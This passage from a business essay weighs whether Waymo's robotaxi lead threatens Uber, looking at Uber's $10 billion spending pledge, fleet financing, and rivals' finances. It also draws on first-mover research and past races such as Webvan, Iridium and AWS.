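Free cash flow was another $2.54 billion in the third quarter, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). Uber had given no specific timeline for spending the $10 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Uber forecasts weak quarterly profit, doubles down on robotaxi investment plans* (2026), a Reuters report. If Uber spreads the spending over five years, it will use about a fifth of its free cash flow. Uber normally aims to spend half on buying back shares, so about 30% would be left for everything else. If it spends the money in two years, nothing will be left after buybacks, and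 it will have to borrow more or buy back fewer shares.

Uber is spending more on food delivery than on robotaxis and buying back billions of dollars of its own shares, which it probably wouldn't do if it thought robotaxis were about to destroy it. It could instead be preparing to depend less on rides. Szumski points out that Uber's quarterly delivery bookings are now within $1 billion of its ride bookings.

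Buying stakes in other companies has made Uber's profits harder to predict. Uber recorded a pre-tax loss of $476 million on its stakes in the third quarter, which helped reduce its net income to $512 million, according to secwatch.observer. In the previous quarter it recorded a gain of $1.6 billion. These are changes in estimated value, so they do not reduce the cash available for cars. They may have little to do with robotaxis, because Uber has long held large stakes in Grab and Didi.

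### Pricing 120,000 cars

The title of TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) combines three separate figures. The 15 cities are Uber's target for the end of 2026. Its partners have committed 120,000 cars to its network over the coming years. The $10 billion will pay for some of those cars and much else.

Khosrowshahi said the Lucid that Uber plans to use could cost $70,000–80,000. The table applies that range to all 120,000 cars and includes a cheaper car and one priced like Waymo's for comparison. Chargers add $15,000–30,000 per car, as before.

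| Price per car | 120,000 cars | Cars and chargers |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $6.0 billion | $7.8–9.6 billion |
| $70,000 | $8.4 billion | $10.2–12.0 billion |
| $80,000 | $9.6 billion | $11.4–13.2 billion |
| $150,000 | $18.0 billion | $19.8–21.6 billion |

Uber will not own all 120,000 vehicles. Developers such as Zoox have their own fleets, while Uber or its fleet partners would own the Lucids. Uber has not published how ownership will be split, but Krishnamurthy cited the 120,000 as an example of where Uber's balance sheet would help, so the company probably expects to pay for many of them at first.

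If Uber owned all the cars, at $75,000 each, they would cost $9 billion, three times the value of all its long-lived assets at the end of 2025. Writing them off over four years would cost $2.25 billion a year, while Uber expects its depreciation and similar charges to total only $450–550 million in 2026. But Uber would keep the owner's share of each fare as well as its usual cut.

That fleet is years away. Uber expects to go from about 700 driverless cars at the end of 2026 to more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse. If it has 2,000 at the end of 2027 and doubles the number every year, it will not reach 120,000 until late 2033. At 25 rides a day each, those cars would provide 21 million rides a week, or 7% of the 300 million weekly trips and deliveries Uber handles now.

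Uber can find partners more easily than it can find cars. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, counts more than 30 developers of autonomous vehicles, including Zoox, which first put its cars on Uber's app in November. If they all have to collect their own driving data, each will pay for much of the same work. Uber's AV Labs team is trying to avoid that by sending out hundreds of cars with sensors and sharing the recordings with every partner. This could make it cheaper for the partners to catch up with Waymo, though recordings of people driving do not show how a partner's own software would behave.

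### Is Uber's business shrinking?

Incumbents will struggle to raise money if they are losing riders when they need it. But Uber's ride bookings grew 18% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Only 25% of its US profit comes from its top 20 cities, so most comes from places where robotaxis are rare or absent.

Uber also says its share of the ride-hailing market in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix was higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier, including in the areas robotaxis serve. It did not define that market, so the figures may leave out Waymo, in which case Uber's share could have risen just because it was beating Lyft. If Waymo is included, the claim is much more impressive and suggests that Lyft has taken most of the losses.

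Lower fares probably helped Uber. By the second quarter, it was using savings on insurance to reduce prices, with some of the country's largest cuts in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and its trips grew faster there than elsewhere. Uber's Bay Area fares had been rising when Obi measured them in late 2025, so the cuts reversed that trend. They may also have contributed to Waymo's weak summer in California, though the pause on freeways is an obvious alternative explanation. Uber could make its rides more competitive this way without buying cars.

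### Lyft, Grab and Didi

Lyft could not match Uber's pledge. Its free cash flow was a little over $1 billion in 2025, enough to buy about 14,000 cars at $75,000 each. Some of that cash was set aside for insurance claims it will have to pay later. A fare cut of about 60 cents a ride would wipe out its adjusted EBITDA, so Lyft is much closer than Uber to the poorer firm in Telser's story.

Lyft has therefore avoided the most expensive choices. In 2021, it sold its self-driving unit to a subsidiary of Toyota for $550 million, some of it payable over five years. Its later deals rely on other companies' cars. Under a 2025 plan, the Japanese conglomerate Marubeni would own robotaxis in Dallas fitted with Mobileye's driving systems. Lyft also agreed to look after Waymo's cars in Nashville. These arrangements are cheap for Lyft but give it little control over where the cars go.

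Grab, the largest ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, had more than $7 billion in cash and similar assets in late 2025, and about $2 billion of debt. It has bought stakes in several developers, including WeRide, its partner for a small driverless project in Singapore. Grab has more time than Lyft to adapt because drivers in Jakarta or Manila earn far less than American drivers, so replacing them saves less. Within the region, robotaxis are most likely to pay off early in Singapore, where wages are high and drivers are in short supply.

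Didi, which dominates ride-hailing in China, still develops its own driving system. It spreads the cost by selling shares in its self-driving subsidiary, which raised 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) in October 2025, and by designing a robotaxi with the carmaker GAC. Didi faces several competitors with working driverless services, but it can buy cars far more cheaply than an American company.

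### What investors and lenders think

Uber's shares fell 13% between the start of 2026 and early August, partly because investors feared that robotaxis would disrupt its business, according to TechSpot. The Next Web calls Waymo the "nightmare scenario" for Uber.

Investors reacted most clearly in July, when Waymo's plan to use its own app in Austin and Atlanta cut Uber's share price by more than 4%. Uber has about 2.05 billion shares, so its value fell by roughly $5.6 billion. Losing business in two cities wouldn't justify a fall that large, because an average city in Uber's top 20 supplies a little over 1% of its US profit, and Uber would keep some business in both. Investors probably took the news as a sign that Waymo would leave Uber out elsewhere too.

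Other price moves are harder to interpret. Uber's shares fell about 3% before the market opened on the day of the $10 billion pledge, but that morning Uber also forecast lower profits than analysts expected. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber (UBER) Climbs 4.4% on Q3 2026 Earnings Report Day* (2026), the shares were up about 4.4% on the afternoon of 4 November. Uber announced its target of 2,000 cars that day, along with its quarterly results.

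A lower share price matters most to a company that needs to sell shares. Uber is buying back its own shares, and the fall in price makes them cheaper. If it had to sell shares instead, it would need to issue about 15% more of them after a 13% fall to raise the same amount.

Uber's debt also looks cheap. In September 2024, it sold ten-year bonds at 4.8% interest, about 1.1 percentage points more than the US government was paying. Waymo's loan costs 5.25 points over its benchmark, as Dina reported. The dates and benchmarks differ, but a gap of about 4 points on $5 billion comes to about $200 million a year. Uber's terms may get worse as it borrows for Delivery Hero, though it expects to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which signals a relatively safe borrower.

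Smaller incumbents have also borrowed cheaply. In 2025, Grab raised $1.5 billion and Lyft raised at least $450 million by selling bonds that pay no interest. Buyers accepted this because they can exchange the bonds for shares if the share price rises enough, so the bonds could still prove expensive for existing shareholders. But investors who expected either company to collapse would not have wanted that option.

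The evidence so far contradicts the claim that incumbents must raise money on worse terms than the leader, which is the last step in Kalanick's argument when it is extended to capital. Waymo on its own pays more to borrow than Uber does. It has an advantage in capital only because Alphabet is willing to keep funding it.

Szumski's November 2026 note for Morningstar is more cautious because Waymo's solo launches may push Uber into owning cars. Investors would then own a company that bears the risk of idle cars as well as collecting a fee. He still kept his estimate of Uber's value at $76 a share, so he does not seem to expect ownership to ruin the company. He also gave Uber a "narrow" moat, Morningstar's label for an advantage it expects to last at least ten years, but rated the uncertainty as very high.

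### Could someone else own the cars?

Uber would prefer banks, investment funds or specialist fleet companies to buy the cars, much as outside owners buy planes and lease them to airlines. Khosrowshahi predicted in August 2025 that there would be "plenty of financing to go around" once Uber had shown how much a car could earn each day (Kumaresan, 2025, *Uber CEO Hints At More Robotaxi Partnerships And Strong Investor Demand*). That November, Uber's finance chief at the time said the company would use its own balance sheet early on to establish what a fleet could earn, according to Platform Aeronaut. In August 2026, Krishnamurthy said Uber was still working with outside investors on how to structure such deals.

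Whether those investors come depends mostly on fares and on how busy the cars are. Suppose an outside owner buys a robotaxi for $75,000, wants a 10% return, and has the same other costs as in the worked example. Uber takes 20% of each fare, and the developer of the driving system charges $2 a ride.

| Average fare | Rides a day needed |
|---|---|
| $19.69, Waymo's Bay Area average | 12 |
| $17.47, Uber's Bay Area average | 14 |
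| $15.00 | 18 |
| $12.00 | 26 |

Khosrowshahi said in August that robotaxis on Uber often made somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s in trips a day. If that is typical, an outside owner would do very well at current fares and roughly break even at a $12 fare. But "often" could mean only in the best cities, and 120,000 cars might not be as busy as a few hundred.

The owner also bears risks that are hard to insure against. A better driving system could make the car obsolete before it wears out, or the developer could go out of business and leave the car without software updates. Banks that have financed ordinary taxis have little experience with either risk, so lenders would want a higher return or a promise from Uber to cover some of the losses.

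Such a promise would keep the cars off Uber's balance sheet but leave it with much of the risk. If fares fell to $12 and each car gave 20 rides a day, the owner would fall about $12,000 per car short of the 10% return each year. Guaranteeing that return on 120,000 cars would cost Uber $1.4 billion a year, and Uber would have to pay it during a price war, when it was also earning less from all its other rides.

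## What happened to earlier leads that were built on heavy spending?

Uber won an expensive race against Lyft in the United States and lost another to Didi in China. Many of the investors who funded the win over Lyft earned poor returns. Uber left China with shares in Didi that were worth, at least for a while, several times what it had lost there. In these races and most of the others below, whether a firm kept its lead is a separate question from whether its investors did well.

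### When it helps to be first

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Lieberman and Montgomery reviewed the existing research and found three ways a pioneer can benefit from moving early. It can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites, before rivals do. Its customers may also find it expensive or inconvenient to switch to a later brand. A decade later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

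Followers have advantages too. They can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. They can also adopt a newer technology, or exploit a pioneer's slowness to change.

Waymo has a strong claim to a technological advantage, but its claim to other first-mover advantages is weak because riders switch apps easily and a dense network in one city doesn't help in the next. Lieberman (2010), in *first mover advantage*, warns that a technological lead is hard to keep where progress is fast, because rivals get more chances to overtake the pioneer.

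Copying an innovation usually costs less than inventing it, but it is still expensive. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites Edwin Mansfield's 1981 finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and did so within four years in 60% of cases. If the same ratio held for a driving system that cost Waymo $15 billion, a follower would need a little under $10 billion. The innovations Mansfield studied had nothing to do with driving software, so this is only a rough check on the $10 billion in the earlier example.

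Rivals also respond faster than they used to. In a study of 46 major innovations that Lieberman and Montgomery cite, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986.

### How often pioneers fail

By the early 1990s, most research suggested that pioneers did very well. Much of it used a database called PIMS, in which businesses described their own history. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 29%. But 52% of the firms called themselves pioneers, sometimes several competitors in the same market. The database also left out firms that had closed.

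Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, using accounts written when each market was new. They drew on 450 articles and 125 books. They defined the pioneer as the first firm to sell the product, and counted it as a failure if it stopped selling under its original brand. They could identify the pioneer and follow it to 1990 in 36 categories. They also followed the "early leader", the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

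| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average gap was five years.

A little arithmetic shows how much the failures matter. Seventeen of the 36 pioneers failed, so their market share was zero. The 19 survivors had an average share of 19%:

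**(19 × 19% + 17 × 0%) ÷ 36 = 10%**

Studying only the surviving pioneers makes pioneers' market share look nearly twice as large as it is. The mistake is easy to make because only the survivors are still around to answer questions. Golder and Tellis give the example of Howard Johnson's, which a financial magazine called a "pioneer in restaurant franchising" in 1967, though most people today would guess that the phrase described McDonald's.

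Their own comparison has a similar weakness. They picked each pioneer at the start of its market, before anyone knew how it would do, but a firm counted as an early leader only if it had already succeeded. The 8% failure rate for early leaders therefore doesn't show how a firm that waits and enters second is likely to do, because it leaves out the many such firms that failed.

The result also depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery count it as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis reply that if categories are narrow enough, every leader is a pioneer. Waymo can also be classified either way. It pioneered robotaxis in the US, which puts it in the group where nearly half failed. But it entered ride-hailing about a decade after Uber with a better-funded product, much like the late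 entrants that took over the markets Golder and Tellis studied.

Two of Golder and Tellis's findings are more discouraging for Waymo. Pioneers of durable goods failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% for non-durable goods, a gap they attributed to faster technological change. In the post-war markets, the typical pioneer led for only five years.

Market share is also a poor guide to profit. William Boulding and Markus Christen, whose work Lieberman and Montgomery describe, found that pioneers in the PIMS data were more profitable for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Twelve years of higher profit would be long enough to hurt Uber, but a new generation of technology can end that advantage sooner. Europe's first mobile networks lost their advantage in both share and profit when 3G replaced 2G, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned,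 Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he thinks a small start-up has little choice but to try.

### Five questions for six races

Averages over soap and sewing machines cannot explain why a particular lead lasted. Five questions help to compare individual cases:

1. Did the cost of serving each customer fall as the firm grew?
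2. Did people already want the service?
3. Could rivals copy the technology?
4. Could customers switch freely?
5. Could the firm pay its way before outside money ran out?

The six cases below are famous mostly because they ended in great success or great embarrassment, so they illustrate what is possible but can't be used to estimate the probability that Waymo's lead will last. The leader stayed ahead in three of them. Even in a random sample of six, that result would be consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 88%.

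### The subsidy wars

Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010, using professional drivers and black cars. In 2012, two other San Francisco start-ups, Sidecar and Lyft, let ordinary people give rides in their own cars. Uber copied them the next year. It had therefore led in phone hailing by about two years, but it followed Sidecar and Lyft into the cheap service that made it huge. Sidecar couldn't raise enough money to match Uber's and Lyft's discounts and bonuses, and it closed at the end of 2015. A comparison of Uber and Lyft today leaves Sidecar out, just as PIMS left out firms that had closed.

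Uber raised $13.7 billion of venture capital before it went public in May 2019, according to the data company PitchBook. By then Uber had more than 65% of the ride-hailing market in the US and Canada. It kept losing money for years, and its accumulated losses peaked at $32.8 billion at the end of 2022, according to edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc*. That figure overstates what the race with Lyft cost, because it also covers food delivery and every other country Uber entered, and about $7 billion of it came from a fall in the value of Uber's stakes in other companies in 2022.

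Uber itself eventually did very well. It made its first annual operating profit as a public company in 2023. In 2025 it reported an operating profit of $5.6 billion and free cash flow of $9.8 billion.

Uber investors' returns depended mostly on when they bought. The venture capital firm Benchmark, which first invested in 2011, put in tens of millions of dollars and owned 11% just before the public offering. At the offering price of $45 a share, its stake was worth almost $7 billion. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which helped pay for the most expensive years, bought $3.5 billion of shares in 2016 at $48.77 each. Ten years later, after the news about Waymo's plans for Austin and Atlanta, the price was a little below $66, a gain of about 3% a year. Buyers at the public offering had gained about 5.5% a year. The price would have had to be about $89 for them to have earned 10% a year.

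Lyft survived too. Its bookings grew 17% to $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Q3 2026* (2026), and it would have made a profit without $117.9 million of legal, tax and regulatory charges. But its shareholders lost heavily. Lyft was valued at $24 billion when it went public in March 2019, according to Statista, and at $6.26 billion in August 2026, according to StockStory's *Lyft’s (NASDAQ:LYFT) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates, Increases Its Active Riders* (2026). The share price fell by more than the 74% these figures imply, because Lyft has issued more shares since.

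Uber was worth about three times as much as Lyft when the two went public. In early 2026, Uber was worth $156 billion, according to AlphaStreet, about 25 times Lyft's value that August. Food delivery explains some of the difference. Still, a firm can lose a race for capital without disappearing, and this is more likely to happen to an incumbent than the sudden collapse Kalanick feared.

Uber entered China behind two rivals, Didi and Kuaidi. Both started in 2012 and were already paying passengers and taxi drivers to use their apps when Uber formally launched in Shanghai in early 2014. They merged in February 2015. Uber tried to catch up with its own subsidies and was losing about $1 billion a year in China by early 2016. Didi also had wealthy backers, including Tencent, whose messaging and payment app WeChat let Didi reach hundreds of millions of people.

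Uber's fight with Didi in China ended in August 2016, a few days after the Chinese government published rules that banned fares below cost. Uber, which had lost roughly $2 billion in China, gave Didi its business there in exchange for shares. Uber's own stake in Didi was about 18%, worth a little over $6 billion at the company's $35 billion valuation at the time.

Uber's investors came out ahead on paper despite losing the Chinese market to Didi, but Didi's later investors did not. Didi went public in New York in June 2021 at $14 a share. Within days, Chinese regulators began investigating the company and ordered app stores to remove its app. They also blocked new customers from signing up until January 2023. By the time the shares left the New York Stock Exchange in June 2022, they had lost more than 80% of their value. At that price, Uber's remaining stake of about 12% was worth roughly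 $1.3 billion, less than Uber had lost in China. Didi still leads the Chinese market, and it returned to profit in 2023.

Uber also swapped its business in Southeast Asia for shares in Grab in 2018. At the end of 2025, it still held Grab shares worth $2.67 billion, according to edgar.tools. If Uber ever had to give up on some American cities, it would surely prefer a deal like these. But Didi and Grab wanted Uber's riders and drivers, as well as an end to the subsidies. Waymo doesn't need drivers, and American competition regulators might well stop it from buying its largest rival.

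### Scooters, groceries and satellites

Bird launched its first electric scooters in Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. Investors valued it at $2 billion within a year and put in more than $700 million before it went public. Its lead lasted about five months. Its rival Lime had scooters on the street by February 2018, since anyone could buy similar ones from the same Chinese manufacturers.

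Bird's main problem was that its scooters broke quickly. Suppose a $500 scooter gives five rides a day and each ride leaves 70 cents after charging and repairs. The scooter needs 143 days to pay for itself. If it is stolen or wrecked after 60 days, the firm has earned $210 and lost $290. A fleet of 10,000 such scooters loses $2.9 million every two months. Later models lasted much longer, but by then several firms were sharing each city and local governments were limiting their fleets.

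The New York Stock Exchange delisted Bird in September 2023 after the company's market value fell below $15 million, and Bird filed for bankruptcy that December. Its lenders bought the business in 2024 for about $145 million. Scooter rentals continued, but shareholders lost nearly everything.

Webvan, an online grocer, raised more than $800 million and began deliveries in the San Francisco area in June 1999. Peapod, another online grocer, had started in Illinois a decade earlier, but Webvan led in automation and size. It built a warehouse in Oakland to handle about 8,000 orders a day, and signed a $1 billion agreement to build 26 more like it while that warehouse was still far from full.

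An underused warehouse, like an idle robotaxi, still has fixed costs. Suppose a warehouse costs $80,000 a day to run, however many orders come in. With 8,000 orders, that is $10 each. With 2,000, it is $40, which is more than a grocer keeps from a $100 order after paying for the food. Webvan needed people to change how they shopped, and too few did so in time. It closed in July 2001, about two years after its first delivery. By then, its shares had fallen from $15 in its public offering to 6 cents.

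The demand did come, but it went to other firms. Instacart, founded in 2012, avoided the warehouses by paying people to collect groceries from existing shops. It did well enough that DoorDash agreed to buy it in 2026, after Uber also held talks, as Szumski notes.

Iridium, a satellite phone company created by Motorola, was even less able to start small. Its phones needed a network of 66 satellites to work everywhere on earth, so it spent about $5 billion before selling its first call in November 1998. It was more than a year ahead of its closest rival, Globalstar. But Motorola's engineers had conceived the system in 1987, and in the 11 years before it launched, ordinary mobile networks had reached most of the places where business travellers went. Iridium's phones cost about $3,000 and worked badly indoors, and calls cost several dollars a minute. The company filed for bankruptcy nine months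 after launch, with around 20,000 customers.

In December 2000, a group of investors bought the satellites and the rest of the network for $25 million, half a cent for every dollar originally spent on them. That low price greatly changed the economics of running the same satellites.

| | Original investors | Buyers in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for the network | $5 billion | $25 million |
| Yearly profit needed for a 10% return | $500 million | $2.5 million |
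| The same, per customer, with 20,000 customers | $25,000 | $125 |

The American military signed a two-year contract worth $72 million, nearly three times the purchase price. Under its new owners, Iridium found steady customers in shipping, aviation and remote mining. It later paid about $3 billion for a new set of satellites and had more than 2 million subscribers by 2024, but the original shareholders got nothing from this recovery.

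### Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies over the internet. It launched its two main services in 2006. Microsoft began selling a comparable service in 2010, and Google began renting out general-purpose machines in 2012. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has said AWS had a seven-year head start, though it seems closer to four years if measured to Microsoft's launch.

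Amazon has never said what AWS cost in its early years, but it cannot have been much compared with spending on robotaxis. From 2006 to 2010, all of Amazon spent about $2.1 billion on property and equipment, including warehouses. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost almost as much in the third quarter of 2026.

AWS could also grow in step with its customers, adding a few thousand servers to serve a few thousand customers. As the data centres grew, Amazon got cheaper hardware and spread its engineering costs over more business. It cut its prices dozens of times. Start-ups were already paying for servers, so Amazon did not have to create demand for computing power.

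AWS, Amazon's cloud business, earned an operating profit of $39.8 billion in 2024, more than half of Amazon's total. It had about 30% of the cloud market that year, compared with about 20% for Microsoft. Amazon's shareholders did very well, partly for other reasons. But AWS's lead did not keep out competitors such as Microsoft, which entered years later and still built a very large, profitable cloud business.

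### Where robotaxis fit

| | Costs fell with scale | Demand already there | Rivals could copy | Customers could switch freely | Paid its way in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Lyft, US | A little, within each city | Yes | Yes, in months | Yes | Yes, after years of losses |
| Didi and Uber, China | A little, within each city | Yes | Yes, in months | Yes | Didi did; Uber sold |
| Bird | Hardly | Partly | Yes, in months | Yes | No |
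| Webvan | Only if warehouses were full | Too little | Yes | Yes | No |
| Iridium | Yes, steeply | Very little at its prices | Yes, for billions of dollars | Yes, where ordinary mobiles worked | No, but its buyers did |
| AWS | Yes | Yes | Yes, over several years | No | Yes |
| Robotaxis, late 2026 | Development yes, cars only a little | Yes | Yes, over several years | Yes | Not yet |

Waymo's development spending is like Iridium's spending on satellites, a large early cost that can be spread over more customers as the service grows. Its cars are more like Bird's scooters, because each extra one costs about as much as the last and the business depends on how long each survives. But a robotaxi that lasts four years has far more time than a scooter to earn back its price. Waymo can also operate with partial coverage, since 100 robotaxis can serve part of Dallas, whereas 30 satellites would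 have left gaps in Iridium's network.

Demand for robotaxis resembles demand for Uber in 2012, since people already pay for rides. Webvan is still a warning against expanding too fast. If Waymo's 20,000 cars are each to give 20 rides a day, it will need 2.8 million rides a week, more than five times what it provides now. Waymo can order cars much faster than it can win that many riders. Its position is safer than Webvan's in one respect, because it can drive surplus cars to another city, while Webvan could not move its Oakland warehouse.

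AWS is the closest match for how quickly rivals can copy a leader. Microsoft needed about four years to offer something comparable, and Tesla's driverless service came more than five years after Waymo's. Money alone did not close the gap quickly in either market. But AWS's rivals had to build their own data centres and the software to run them, while Waymo's next rival may be able to rent a driving system and so could arrive much faster than Tesla did.

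Waymo's riders can switch to a competitor more easily than AWS customers can. A company that has written its software around Amazon's services may need months of engineering work to move, so each year of Amazon's head start gave it customers who were likely to stay. Waymo's early years have given it a good reputation, but nothing that makes it similarly hard for riders to leave. The American ride-hailing market is a better comparison. Uber kept most of that market even though riders could switch at any moment, but for about a decade neither Uber nor Lyft made money.

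Alphabet can fund Waymo for a long time, as Amazon could fund AWS, though AWS needed far less money. Iridium also had a rich parent, Motorola, which eventually refused to put in more money, as Ford and GM later did with Argo AI and Cruise.

If Alphabet ever did the same, Uber could still be at risk. Suppose a buyer got Waymo's $15 billion driving system for $1.5 billion. At the margin per ride in the worked example, the buyer would need about 2,800 busy cars to earn a 10% return on that price, and Waymo already has more cars than that. Alphabet's shareholders would have lost most of their investment in the system, but Uber would face a competitor that could afford to charge less than Waymo does now.

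Waymo's buyer would have to pay a large team of engineers to keep the driving system up to date as streets, vehicles and traffic rules change. Iridium's buyer did not have that expense, because satellites already in orbit can carry calls for years with a fairly small staff on the ground. Many of Waymo's best people might also have left before the sale.
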